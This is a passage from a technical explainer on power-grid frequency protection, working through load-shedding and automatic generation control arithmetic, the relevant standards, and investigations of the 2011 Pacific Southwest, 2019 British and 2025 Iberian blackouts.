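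Frequency reaches 59.5 hertz after 0.67 seconds and drops to 59.425 before the first block disconnects. The deficit is now 4%, so the fall slows to 0.3 hertz per second, and frequency reaches 59.3 after another 0.42 seconds. It drops another 0.03 hertz before the second block disconnects, reaching its lowest point of 59.27 about 1.3 seconds after the original loss. The relays have shed 12% of the load to cover a 10% deficit.

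In this simplified grid, the extra 2% raises frequency by 0.15 hertz per second, returning it to 60 in about five seconds. If the relays had shed exactly 10%, frequency would have stopped falling but stayed at 59.27 hertz, with nothing in reserve if another generator failed. The surplus also covers relays that fail to trip. Low frequency is risky because generators have their own underfrequency relays, which disconnect them for protection and worsen the shortage. In the north-east, where an older unit disconnects too early, someone has to arrange for additional load shedding about equal to that unit's average output. Shedding the extra 2% means that some customers lose power even though the grid could, in principle, have kept supplying them.

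### Two real programmes

The north-eastern programme for larger utilities resembles the example. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) gives the figures for continental Europe, where normal frequency is 50 hertz.

| | North-eastern North America | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 59.5 Hz | 49 Hz |
| Last threshold | 58.9 Hz | 48 Hz |
| Steps | 4, plus a delayed one | At least 6 |
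| Size of each step | 6.5–7.5% of load | At most 10% of load |
| Total | 29.5–31.5% | 45% |
| Timing | At least 0.1 s relay delay; 0.3 s in all | No intentional delay |

The delayed step in the north-east sheds another 2–3% if frequency is still below 59.5 hertz after ten seconds. It covers cases where the earlier blocks stop the fall but frequency stays low. The European rules give each country a target that rises in a straight line from 5% of load at 49 hertz to 45% at 48, and allow a deviation of 7 percentage points either way. At 48.5 hertz the target is 25%, so a country is allowed to have shed between 18% and 32%.

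The programmes also differ on the delay. The north-eastern one requires a short wait, which makes false trips less likely. The European rule forbids utilities from adding any delay beyond the time the relay and breaker need, which makes shedding faster but false trips somewhat more likely.

A reviewer can check one relay by reading its settings, but a whole programme needs simulation because the relays interact with generators and with each other. PRC-006-5, the continent-wide edition of NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, requires planners to simulate deficits of up to 25% in parts of the grid that might separate from the rest. Simulated frequency has to stay between limits that start at 58.0 and 61.8 hertz and tighten with time. There is an upper limit because shedding too much load drives frequency too high. Planners repeat the study at least every five years. If part of the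 grid separates and frequency falls far enough to start the shedding, they have a year to assess how the relays performed.

### Shedding too much

Fixed blocks rarely match the deficit. With blocks of 6%, relays can shed 12% of the load to cover a deficit of 6.1%, almost twice what was necessary. Smaller blocks reduce the excess. In 2023 the Texas regulator approved ERCOT's *Change UFLS Stages and Load Relief Amounts*, which replaces three stages with five of 5% each and adds a minimum delay of 0.1 seconds. The proposed starting date was 1 October 2026.

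The size of each block also varies over time. Planners in the north-east set the percentages for peak conditions, but a feeder through a business district carries a very different share of the region's load at noon than at midnight. NERC accepts that outside peak conditions the load shed can only approximate the prescribed amounts.

Over-shedding gets worse when frequency falls quickly, because a block needs time to disconnect and frequency may pass the next threshold in the meantime. The example shows this if the grid has two more blocks of 6%, at 59.1 and 58.9 hertz. The deficit is 10% in every row:

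| Inertia constant *H* | Time to disconnect a block | Lowest frequency | Load shed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 s | 0.1 s | 59.27 Hz | 12% |
| 4 s | 0.3 s | 59.20 Hz | 12% |
| 2 s | 0.1 s | 59.24 Hz | 12% |
| 2 s | 0.3 s | 58.97 Hz | 18% |

In the last row, frequency falls at 1.5 hertz per second and passes 59.5, 59.3 and 59.1 hertz before the first block has disconnected. Disconnecting the second block turns the deficit into a surplus, but frequency is still below 59.1 hertz when the third block's delay ends, so the third disconnects as well. Although every relay has followed its settings correctly, the grid is left with a surplus of 8%, and frequency rises at 1.2 hertz per second.

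### Low inertia

Inertia constants fall as solar panels, batteries and most wind turbines replace conventional generators. These newer sources connect to the grid through power electronics and normally contribute none of the stored rotational energy that slows a fall in frequency. Small grids are the most exposed. When South Australia lost its connection to the rest of the country in 2016, frequency fell at 6.25 hertz per second, which was too fast for load shedding to work. At that rate, frequency crosses the whole range of Australian thresholds, from 49 to 47 hertz, in 0.32 seconds, about as long as one block in the north-eastern programme takes to disconnect.

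Faster relays help only up to a point, since they have less time to tell a real fall in frequency from a distorted measurement. The Australian operator instead restricted the flow on the connection, so that losing it should not make frequency fall faster than 3 hertz per second. It also required a minimum number of conventional generators to stay on. As at Jim Bridger, the operator keeps the grid within conditions that the automatic scheme can handle.

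### Feeders that export power

Rooftop solar panels can make disconnecting a feeder less effective, or even harmful, during a power shortage. Suppose the customers on a feeder use 5 megawatts and their panels produce 3. The grid supplies the other 2, so disconnecting the feeder reduces demand on the grid by only that much. If the panels produce 7 megawatts, the feeder exports 2 to the grid, and disconnecting it deepens the shortage by that amount. The relay measures frequency but not the direction of power flow, so it disconnects the feeder in either case.

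NERC gives the example of a utility that must be ready to shed 50 megawatts. Its planners checked the feeders for a summer evening, when solar output is low. On a sunny day with low demand, the same feeders might carry only 30 megawatts, and the programme would fall 20 megawatts short even if every relay worked. NERC advises utilities not to use exporting feeders. The European Commission's regulation does not count a step that disconnects no net demand.

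Utilities try to choose feeders with little solar power, but these are becoming harder to find. Some state regulators steer new solar panels towards feeders with spare capacity for them, and NERC points out that utilities have probably picked these same feeders for load shedding.

The way planners count solar power can also decide whether a programme passes its tests. ISO New England, the grid operator for six states, simulated a summer peak with 28,176 megawatts of total demand, of which small solar installations on the feeders met 2,200. A 25% deficit is 6,494 megawatts when calculated from net demand, which excludes the demand met by those installations, and 7,044 when calculated from total demand. The programme met the requirements in the first case and failed in the second. The study was exploratory, but it suggests that a reviewer should ask about the test conditions as well as the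 relay settings.

### Adaptive shedding

One kind of adaptive scheme keeps the thresholds fixed and changes which feeders belong to each block. Hawaii Electric Light has used one on the island of Hawaii since December 2017. By 2019 the island had 101 megawatts of small solar installations, and its highest recorded demand was 191 megawatts. A control-centre program reads the flow on each feeder, calculates how many megawatts each stage should shed, and assigns feeders to match. This addresses feeders whose load has shrunk or that export power. However, it required new relays and controllers at more than 40 substations, and the relays now depend on communication to keep their assignments up to date.

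NERC reports that the scheme performed well in several events. In July 2019, however, a storm disconnected a power station that was supplying 28% of the load, a larger loss than the designers had planned for. Frequency fell at more than 2 hertz per second, nearly all the fast stages tripped, and frequency then rose to 61.0 hertz. The scheme's thresholds, as NERC lists them, are 0.3 hertz apart, and at 2 hertz per second frequency crosses that gap in 0.15 seconds. A relay needs 0.13 seconds plus the time for the breaker to open, so later stages probably tripped before earlier ones had taken effect (the last row of the table), which can happen even when the blocks are exactly the right size.

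A second kind of adaptive scheme sizes the cut from the measured rate of fall. Turned around, the formula gives the deficit:

Δ*P* / *S* = (2*H* / *f*₀) × (rate of fall).

In the first example, a relay that measured 0.75 hertz per second could infer a 10% deficit long before frequency reached 59.5 hertz. The scheme could then shed 10% or slightly more at once, so frequency would fall less far and fewer customers would lose power. *Under Frequency Load Shedding based on PMU Estimates of Frequency and ROCOF* (2018) argues for using the rate of change as a trigger because it can reveal a critical condition while frequency still looks normal. The argument is strongest on low-inertia grids, where waiting for successive thresholds uses up the available time.

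But the calculation needs *H*, which changes as generators start and stop, and which no relay can read from the local voltage. Suppose the scheme is set for an *H* of 4 seconds and the deficit is 10%. If the true *H* is 3 seconds, frequency falls at 1 hertz per second, and the scheme calculates a deficit of 13.3% and sheds too much. If the true *H* is 5 seconds, it calculates 8% and sheds too little. A fixed programme does not estimate the deficit, so a different *H* only changes how soon frequency reaches the next threshold.

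The rate of fall is also harder to measure than frequency, because it is calculated from the small difference between successive frequency readings, so errors in those readings affect it more. The 2018 paper proposes using phasor measurement units, which are precise, time-synchronised sensors, but acknowledges that their signal model fits poorly during sudden disturbances, which is when a load-shedding scheme has to act.

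Averaging more readings reduces the error but takes longer. *Distributed Frequency Emergency Control with Coordinated Edge Intelligence* (2020) simulates smart electrical outlets that shed load only after more than 15 readings, taken 16 milliseconds apart, have met the condition, which takes at least 0.24 seconds. At 0.75 hertz per second, frequency drops by 0.18 hertz in that time, so the outlet still acts well before a relay set at 59.5 hertz. At the rate seen in South Australia, frequency would drop by 1.5 hertz.

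Shedding load early can make up for some error in the amount shed. *Proactive and Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding via PMUs and Particle Filters* (2023) describes a simulation in which the scheme predicted frequency three seconds ahead and underestimated how much load to shed. Frequency still recovered enough for the governors to correct the rest. This was one case of shedding too little, in a simplified grid model.

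Experience in Hawaii is less encouraging. After the 2019 event, the utility switched on a rate-of-fall trigger it had held in reserve. The first version unnecessarily disconnected a small amount of load during ordinary faults that other protection had cleared normally. Quebec's regular programme, by contrast, includes four rate-of-fall stages alongside five fixed thresholds.

The European Commission's regulation permits load shedding based on how fast frequency is falling, but only under fixed conditions. Frequency must already be further from normal than it should be once the grid has settled after any disturbance that operators plan for. It must also be falling faster than it would after the reference incident, the standard loss used in planning. The rate-based stage must stop at the frequency where the fixed steps of ordinary load shedding begin. The grid operator must show that the stage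 is necessary and send the regulator a detailed explanation within 30 days of introducing it.

A bad estimate of the deficit can therefore cause shedding only within a narrow band of frequencies and during an unusually fast fall. If the estimate is too low, the ordinary relays remain as backup. But both conditions for starting depend on measured frequency, so a badly distorted reading could satisfy them by mistake. An operator could apply the same limits to a learned estimate.

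## Automatic generation control: limits on size, speed and data

Because automatic generation control (AGC) runs continuously, it has no table of triggers and planned actions for a reviewer to check. Engineers instead limit how far and how fast AGC can change each power station's output, and they decide in advance what happens when data are missing.

### Area control error

AGC works from one number, the area control error (ACE). NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* (2016), a draft of the North American standard on ACE data, gives the formula

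ACE = (*NI*ₐ − *NI*ₛ) − 10*B*(*F*ₐ − *F*ₛ) − *I*ₘₑ.

*NI*ₐ is the actual net interchange, the power an area exports to its neighbours minus the power it imports, and *NI*ₛ is the scheduled value. *F*ₐ and *F*ₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency. *B*, the frequency bias, is a negative number that specifies how much extra power the area should supply when frequency is low, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz. The factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. *I*ₘₑ corrects for known meter errors and is zero in the examples below.

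Suppose an area exports 20 megawatts more than scheduled, its bias is −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and frequency is 0.02 hertz low. Then

ACE = 20 − 10 × (−50) × (−0.02) = 20 − 10 = 10 megawatts.

A positive ACE means the area is generating too much. Ten of the 20 extra megawatts are support the area must give the rest of the interconnection while frequency is low, so AGC should remove only the other 10.

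The bias term keeps areas from working against each other. When a generator fails in one area, governors across the interconnection raise output. If a neighbouring area's governors supply exactly the amount set by the bias, its ACE is zero and its AGC leaves the extra output in place. The area that lost the generator has a negative ACE, so its AGC replaces the missing power.

### Sharing the correction

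AGC rarely orders the whole correction at once, because generators take time to respond and ACE fluctuates. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), a set of common rules for the transmission operators of continental Europe, requires a proportional-integral controller. The proportional part responds to the present ACE, and the integral part responds to ACE added up over time. With a proportional term of 20% and an integral time of 100 seconds, both within the policy's typical ranges, a steady ACE of 10 megawatts produces a correction of 2 megawatts immediately and another 0.1 megawatts every second.

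The program then divides the correction among the generators. A common method gives each one a participation factor, which is its share of the total. Each generator's new output target, or setpoint, is its planned output plus its share of the correction. If AGC has to remove 10 megawatts and three generators have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, their setpoints fall by 5, 3 and 2 megawatts. In *AGC Frequency Control*, a separate dispatch program supplies the planned outputs every five minutes.

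### Limits on output and speed

AEMO's *Automatic Generation Control, SCADA Dispatch Instructions, and Fast Start Facility Operational Behaviour* (2024) covers Western Australia's main grid, where ACE depends only on frequency. Each power station there can report the highest and lowest output it can currently deliver, which may change with the weather or a plant fault. The control centre does not send a setpoint outside these limits. The reported values have to be right, because if a station that is starting up still reports a maximum of zero, AGC can't raise its output.

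AGC usually has to stay within a much narrower range, set by the regulation reserve that the station's operator has agreed to provide. For example, a station with a planned output of 200 megawatts and 20 megawatts of reserve in each direction can receive setpoints between 180 and 220 megawatts. If the plan changes, the range moves gradually with it. A station that provides no reserve follows its plan, and AGC can't use it to correct frequency.

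The range can widen in an emergency. If the same station also provides 50 megawatts of contingency reserve, its upper limit rises from 220 to 270 megawatts once the frequency leaves its normal band and AGC switches to contingency mode. This is similar to arming in a remedial action scheme.

The control centre enforces the output limits and the reserved range, but the station's own control system is responsible for keeping to the ramp limit. AEMO's program does not restrict its setpoints to what a station can reach at its maximum ramp rate. In one of AEMO's examples, a station with a ramp limit of 15 megawatts a minute has five minutes to go from 100 to 130 megawatts. The control centre sends eight small increases that average 6 megawatts a minute, and the station carries out each one at its own rate.

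AEMO can also send a station a lower ramp limit, but normally does so only in unusual conditions or to restrain very fast equipment. The limit matters more as batteries replace steam turbines, because a boiler and turbine can't change output quickly whatever the control centre sends, while a battery can go from zero to full power in about a second unless its software prevents it. The limit does not slow the station's own governor response, which has to stay fast after a contingency.

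The deadband is the smallest setpoint change that the control centre will send to a power station. With a deadband of 3 megawatts, the control centre doesn't send a setpoint of 102 megawatts to a station whose last one was 100. Some stations can't follow very small changes anyway. A deadband also filters out minor measurement noise, but it doesn't protect against a large false reading.

### Missing and invalid data

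Besides the output and ramp limits on what AGC orders, there are rules for the measurements it uses. FERC (2017) approved BAL-005-1 to replace the North American standard BAL-005-0.2b. The final text, NERC's *Balancing Authority Control*, requires balancing authorities to design their systems to collect the data for ACE at least every six seconds. Frequency meters must be accurate to 0.001 hertz and available 99.95% of the year, which allows about 4.4 hours without a reading. The system that calculates ACE must be available 99.5% of the year, which allows about 44 hours out of service. If a balancing authority can't calculate ACE for more than 30 minutes in a row, it must tell its reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of the start of the problem.

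Operators must also be able to see quality flags, which mark a measurement as missing or invalid. NERC reasons that an operator who doubts the data will act late. The standard does not specify what AGC should do with a flagged value. A program could ignore the measurement, use another meter, keep the last good value, or suspend control. These choices have different consequences, so a reviewer has to ask what the program does after it raises a flag.

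Two neighbouring areas must take the flow on a shared line from a common source. Suppose the shared meter overstates the flow from area A to area B by 300 megawatts. A's ACE is then 300 megawatts too high and B's is 300 megawatts too low, so AGC lowers generation in A and raises it in B. If both areas have enough reserve, the two errors cancel and frequency doesn't change, although the actual flow between the areas is now wrong. If only A uses the faulty reading, nothing offsets its error and the whole interconnection runs short of power.

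### A false reading of 300 megawatts

Suppose only one area receives the false reading, with no quality flag, and it has five generating units on AGC. Each unit can ramp at 10 megawatts a minute and has 20 megawatts of reserve in each direction. AGC calculates a nonexistent surplus of 300 megawatts and, in the worst case, orders the full reduction immediately.

Together, the five units can change their output by 50 megawatts a minute. Their output is 50 megawatts too low after one minute and 100 too low after two. By then all five have reached the bottom of their ranges, so their output stops falling. The table compares this with what would happen if one or both limits were missing.

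| Limits in force | Wrong reduction after 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 6 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Range and ramp | 50 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Ramp only | 50 MW | 100 MW | 300 MW |
| Range only | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Neither | 300 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW |

The ramp limit gives operators time to notice a wrong movement, and the range limits the damage if they don't. This example assumes that the units start at their planned outputs. If AGC had already correctly raised each one by 20 megawatts, the wrong movement could total 200 megawatts and take four minutes, so a reviewer should test the full distance from the top of the range to the bottom.

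A 100-megawatt shortage does more harm in a smaller interconnection. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) puts continental Europe's combined response at about 27,000 megawatts per hertz, so the shortage would lower frequency there by less than 0.004 hertz. In a small interconnection with a response of 500 megawatts per hertz, it would lower frequency by 0.2 hertz. A 300-megawatt shortage there would lower frequency by 0.6 hertz, from 60 to 59.4, which is below the first load-shedding threshold in the north-eastern programme. The neighbours' AGC would not make up the shortage, because it is in the area with the bad meter and so does not count in their ACE.

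The false reading also uses up reserve that the area may need. If a real shortage of 80 megawatts follows, the calculated ACE still shows a surplus, and AGC keeps all five units at the bottom of their ranges.

The same arithmetic would apply to a learned controller if something outside it enforced the limits. In Western Australia the power station enforces its own ramp limit, but the reserved range is part of the AGC system that produces the setpoints, so a fault in that system could affect both the range and the setpoints. AEMO can also send the upper and lower limits to the station, but this is optional, and the specification describes the signals as informative. A station that received them could reject any setpoint outside the range.

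A badly tuned controller could still move the five units from the bottom of their ranges to the top and back, taking four minutes each way, without breaking any of these limits. To rule that out, a reviewer would need evidence about the controller itself, or another limit on how often it may reverse direction.

### Losing contact with a power station

Under AEMO's specification, a power station holds its last setpoint for 10 seconds if communication fails. If the link is still down after that, the station switches to local control, and its operators follow instructions from AEMO's market system or directly from AEMO. When AEMO disables AGC, because of an internal failure or because a station repeatedly fails to respond, the station holds its last setpoint for 40 seconds before switching to local control.

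The delays prevent a station from switching back and forth every time a signal drops out briefly. Holding the setpoint during the delay does little harm. The station ramping from 100 to 130 megawatts in five minutes would fall 1 megawatt behind its plan in 10 seconds and 4 megawatts behind in 40, and AEMO's example allows it to be 6 megawatts off.

Both changes of control have to happen without a jump in output. Suppose AGC has raised a station to 215 megawatts and its planned output is 200. When the station switches to local control, it moves from 215 to 200 no faster than any ramp limit it has received from AEMO. During local control, AGC keeps updating its setpoint to match the station's actual output, although the station isn't following that setpoint. If the output is 190 megawatts when AGC takes over again, the first setpoint is 190 rather than the 215 from before the failure.

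If the signal returns before the delay runs out, AGC resumes automatically. If it returns later, the station normally needs approval from AEMO's control room to go back to AGC, which gives someone a chance to check whether the problem has been fixed. Otherwise, a link that fails every few minutes would keep switching the station on and off AGC.

Before a station goes into service on AGC, engineers test both cases. They interrupt the link and restore it before the delay runs out, then interrupt it for longer and confirm that the station stays in local control when the signal returns. The same tests would work for a learned controller, since they only concern what the station does when it loses the controller's signal.

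### When the last value is the problem

Holding the last setpoint is a reasonable failure state for a few seconds, but it becomes riskier as conditions change. A station whose output AGC raised during a shortage may still be producing extra power after the shortage has become a surplus. A battery that holds a high output will eventually run out of energy.

Holding an old measurement can be worse than holding an old setpoint, because AGC keeps moving other generators in response to the old measurement, while a station with an old setpoint stays still. ENTSO-E describes a case of this in continental Europe. At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a communication line between substations in Austria and Germany failed, and TenneT, which operates part of the German transmission grid, stopped receiving new readings from four power lines to Austria. Its controller continued to use the last total, an export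 of 723 megawatts.

German wind farms were producing 34 gigawatts in strong winds at the time. Over the next day and a half, their output fell to as little as 4 gigawatts, and the real flow on the four lines reversed to an import of up to 330 megawatts. The controller calculated a surplus that did not exist and lowered generation to remove it. The error peaked at about 1,000 megawatts.

The ACE on TenneT's screens looked normal because the controller had balanced the area according to the false reading, but grid frequency stayed an average of 0.03 hertz low. On the evening of 10 January, this deviation coincided with one of the dips that regularly occur when power stations change their schedules on the hour. Frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, the largest deviation since 2006, and an automatic scheme in France cut about 1,700 megawatts of industrial demand under contract.

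Nobody found the cause for 44 hours. The system sent a new measurement only when the value changed, so a broken link looked the same as a steady flow. The controller had two inputs for each line, but both were copies of the same reading, so they matched when TenneT's staff compared them. The staff also telephoned neighbouring operators to compare line flows. Those matched too, because the staff were reading correct values from other meters, which the controller did not use. They found the error only when they compared the controller's inputs with the values from those other meters.

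The limits on size and speed did little to help here. The controller had enough reserve to follow the error to around 1,000 megawatts, and the error grew so slowly that a ramp limit on the generators would hardly have mattered. A limit on the age of each measurement would have been more useful, and it can be simple to calculate. If the flow on a line changes by at most 10 megawatts a minute and the area can tolerate an error of 50 megawatts, the controller may use an old reading for up to five minutes. This limit requires either a time stamp on each reading or a regular signal from the meter, even when the flow is constant.

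ENTSO-E recommended standards for detecting frozen measurements, and also recommended checking the backup measurements on every line between areas. It later reported that operators had introduced measures including best practice for detecting frozen measurements, data quality tests and comparisons.

### Freezing the controller

The European policy also defines what a controller can do when normal operation is no longer appropriate. Every controller must have several operating modes. The area in the first example, which exports 20 megawatts too much while frequency is 0.02 hertz low, shows how much the choice matters:

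| Mode | Error used for control | Direction of the correction |
|---|---:|---|
| Normal | +10 MW | Lower generation |
| Frequency only | −10 MW | Raise generation |
| Line flows only | +20 MW | Lower generation, by more |
| Frozen | None | No change |

In frozen mode, the controller still calculates ACE, but its output stays constant unless an operator changes it by hand. A manual mode lets an operator replace a bad measurement, such as the flow on one line, so the controller can continue with the corrected figure. ENTSO-E's rules, updated in 2024, require these modes but don't give a threshold at which an operator has to freeze the controller.

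In emergencies, the regulation that sets Europe's load-shedding steps also requires operators who are correcting a large frequency deviation by hand to change the controller's mode so that the controller does not interfere (European Commission, 2017). When frequency goes far enough outside its normal range, or the grid splits into separate parts, the operators appoint a frequency leader, usually the operator whose area responds most strongly to changes in frequency. The leader consults the others and then decides which mode each controller should use.

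Someone has to make this decision because normal mode can cause the wrong response when a grid splits. Suppose an area should be exporting 500 megawatts when all its lines to the neighbours trip. Its export falls to zero, so in normal mode the error is −500 megawatts even if frequency is exactly right. AGC would raise generation to supply customers the area can no longer reach, and push frequency too high. In frequency-only mode, the error is zero and AGC doesn't change the generators' output.

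In North America, NERC's *Automatic Generation Control* (2005), an early version of the standard, required balancing authorities to run AGC continuously unless that would harm reliability, and to adjust generation by hand if AGC failed. The later version, BAL-005-1, contains neither requirement and covers only the data used to calculate ACE.

Returning to normal mode also requires care, because the integral part of the controller may still contain a correction from before the freeze. If it had built up 60 megawatts to replace a failed generator, and operators have since replaced that power by other means, the controller could order the same 60 megawatts again. ENTSO-E therefore recommends that operators consider resetting the integral part first. In a proportional-integral controller, the integral part is one number with a known meaning. A learned controller with a memory of past measurements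 may store the equivalent information across many internal values, so its designers would need to provide a safe starting state and test the return to service from it.

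## Incident reports and operating counts

Investigations of the four events below show whether remedial action schemes, load shedding and AGC behaved as designed. In one event, software stopped working. In the other three, the schemes mostly followed their settings, and much of the trouble came from situations the settings did not cover.

### An alarm message one character too long

On 10 December 2019, a grid operator in western North America lost AGC during a weekly software update. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* traces the failure to the wording of an alarm.

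The operator had two control centres, either of which could run AGC alone. Staff installed the new software at the second centre, the dispatcher moved control there, and staff then updated the first. About 75 minutes after the switch, an essential part of the program stopped and would not restart. The dispatcher moved control back to the first centre, where the same part stopped four minutes after the original failure. The operator could no longer calculate ACE automatically or set generation schedules.

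The alarm warned dispatchers when the area's "primary inadvertent interchange", a tally of unscheduled exchange with its neighbours, changed by more than 200 megawatts. The old message showed asterisks for values above 999, so programmers added one character to each of its two number fields. This lengthened the message from 79 characters to 81, but the program had room for only 80. Any alarm of this kind would now stop the program, whatever numbers it contained. The first such alarm came when the tally rose from 71 to 338 megawatts. When the first centre took over, it processed the same change, issued the same alarm and stopped too.

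Duplication would have protected the operator against a fire or a hardware fault at one site, but it did not help here because both sites ran the same code on the same data. The limits on range and ramp rate did not help either, because AGC was not sending wrong orders. The fallback worked, but it depended on the dispatcher calling the power stations to confirm their schedules and tell them to stay at their current output. Staff then restored AGC by telling the program to ignore the alarm, and later that day they shortened the message to 72 characters.

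NERC recommends running changed software in parallel for a while before giving it control, and before changing the other centre. That is good advice, but this fault did not appear during 75 minutes of live control, and a parallel run would have exposed it only if the tally had jumped by more than 200 megawatts during the run. The operator addressed the fault more directly by writing a script that calculates the longest message each alarm can produce and compares it with the space available. Retraining a learned controller is also a software update, so an operator who loaded new weights at both sites on the same day would take the same risk.

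### One scheme sets off another

On 8 September 2011, a disturbance in the Pacific Southwest left about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California without power. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes, according to the FERC/NERC (2012) investigation. FERC (2012) describes how power shifted onto underlying parts of the network, where it lowered voltages and overloaded equipment. Lines and generators then tripped one after another.

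Two automatic schemes acted near the end. One was a remedial action scheme on the S Line, which links the Imperial Irrigation District, east of San Diego, to San Diego's grid. The other was a separation scheme at the San Onofre nuclear power station, north of the city. It was designed to cut the lines running south from the station if their combined current reached 8,000 amperes.

That current had already risen to 7,800 amperes when another line in the Imperial district tripped at 15:37:55. The southern part of the district's network now had to draw all its power from San Diego through the S Line. The S Line scheme responded by tripping generators at Imperial Valley and then the S Line itself. Without those generators, San Diego needed more power from the north, through the lines that the separation scheme was monitoring. The current there reached as much as 9,500 amperes, and the separation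 scheme cut the lines 26 seconds after the Imperial district line had tripped. This disconnected San Diego, northern Baja California and the area around Yuma in Arizona from the rest of the western grid.

When the electrical island collapsed, San Diego Gas & Electric lost 4,293 megawatts of load, leaving 1.4 million customers without power. The Mexican utility CFE lost 2,150 megawatts, leaving 1.1 million customers without power.

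The separation scheme acted as it was set to, because the current had passed its threshold. The S Line scheme took only actions its designers had given it, and nothing in the sequence suggests that either scheme had a broken part. Both schemes stayed within the limits on their triggers and actions, but those limits applied to each scheme separately and did not prevent one scheme from pushing a measured current further past the other's threshold.

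It is harder to say how much difference the S Line scheme made. Only 200 amperes of margin remained before it acted, and the line that tripped just beforehand had also shifted demand onto San Diego, so the separation scheme might have operated anyway. The sequence shows that the S Line scheme made the overload worse, but not that it caused the separation.

It is also only partly clear whether anyone had studied the two schemes together. The Western Interstate Energy Board's *Anticipating and Preparing for Multiple Reliability Coordinators in the Western Interconnection* reports that the region's reliability coordinator violated nine requirements in five standards, in one case because it was unaware of a remedial action scheme that crossed the boundary between two balancing areas. The coordinator's simulations of the next contingency that day must therefore have left out at least that scheme,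 although a planner elsewhere could have studied the two schemes together earlier.

The coordinator's settlement with FERC included a $16 million penalty, but the coordinator could offset $13 million of that by spending on improvements, including better modelling of remedial action schemes in its real-time studies. In 2018, when the West was about to replace this single coordinator with several, the Board warned that schemes were very likely to cross the new boundaries too.

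### Less relief than planned

The British event of 9 August 2019 is the best test of load shedding among the four, because investigators could compare the amount shed with the amount planned. The figures are in *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) by E3C, a committee of government, the energy regulator and industry.

The system operator was holding enough fast-acting reserve to cover the loss of the largest single source of power at the time, which was 1,000 megawatts. After lightning struck a transmission line, the grid lost at least 2,000 megawatts. Output from the Hornsea offshore wind farm dropped from 799 megawatts to 62, a steam turbine at the Little Barford power station stopped, and many small generators disconnected. Reserves halted the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford also stopped, and frequency fell to 48.8 hertz.

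The first of nine load-shedding stages acts at 48.8 hertz. Together, the stages can disconnect up to 60% of demand, but on this occasion the first was enough. It disconnected about 900 megawatts and more than a million customers. Frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the lightning strike, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes.

The threshold and the staging both held, but the size of the block did not match the plan. The first stage should have disconnected about 5% of national demand, and the distribution companies reported 4.0%. E3C offers three possible reasons:

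- The 5% refers to peak demand in a cold winter spell, and this was a Friday in August.
- Frequency may have recovered before some relays had finished timing.
- Feeders with small generators on them carry less net demand than planners expected.

If some relays did not trip because frequency had already recovered, the grid no longer needed them. The small generators are a bigger problem. The operator's simulations suggest that about 550 megawatts of small generation disconnected at this point, most likely because it was on the feeders that the relays had opened. If all of it was, disconnecting 900 megawatts of demand relieved the grid by only about 350 megawatts. E3C cautions that the 550-megawatt estimate comes from a simplified model, so the true relief could have been larger or smaller.

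In Scotland, an incorrect setting caused a distribution company's relays to disconnect 22 megawatts at 48.8 hertz, although the rules did not require any shedding there until 48.5. The error did little harm on a day when the grid needed relief, but evidently no one had noticed it before a real event triggered the relays. The company has since corrected the setting.

Other automatic devices made the fall in frequency worse. Small generators have relays that disconnect them if they appear to be cut off from the main grid. Relays that detect a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave disconnected about 150 megawatts. Relays that respond when frequency changes faster than 0.125 hertz per second disconnected another 350 to 430 megawatts, even though those generators were still connected to the main grid. A further 200 megawatts shut down unexpectedly at 49 hertz.

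MacIver (2021), in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*, closely reproduced the event in a simulation and found that improper operation of small generators and protection systems had contributed significantly to its severity. The simulation study also found that widespread disconnection would have been avoidable if more of the reserve the operator had bought had delivered. On this account, load shedding worked reasonably well, but it was compensating for these other failures.

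### The wrong remedy in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, load shedding operated in Spain and Portugal, but the whole mainland grid of both countries still collapsed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, says the defence plans could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature".

Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. A surplus raises voltage, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and voltage rose.

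*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) analyzes figures from the final report. In the 48 seconds after 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. At a typical setting, this cut the reactive power they absorbed by about 100 megavars. Just after 12:32:57, high-voltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada, disconnecting plants that were producing 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. Voltage rose again, and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation, according to Modern Power Systems.

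Load shedding began only after this. Frequency started to fall at about 12:33:19, and the automatic schemes in both countries acted over the next three seconds. The relevant chapter of the final report, reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026), lists what was disconnected: pumps and distribution customers in Spain, and pumps, industrial consumers and distribution customers in Portugal. The alternating-current lines to France tripped at 12:33:21.5, and the last link, a direct-current line, at 12:33:24.

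The relays appear to have followed their settings. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's finding that shedding operated correctly at the transmission level. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found that the defence plans performed as required in both countries. There is less evidence for the distribution networks, where most customers are connected. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, said in June 2025 that it lacked the information to assess load shedding there.

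Shedding load compensates for missing generation, but it can add to a surplus of reactive power. Customers' equipment absorbs some reactive power, and a heavily loaded line absorbs more than a lightly loaded one. Disconnecting customers reduces both kinds of absorption, so voltage rises and more generators may trip. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, contrasts this situation with a near-collapse in Spain in December 2001, when voltage was falling because demand had outgrown the reactive power available nearby. Shedding load helps when voltage is falling for that reason. A relay that measures only frequency cannot distinguish between the two situations.

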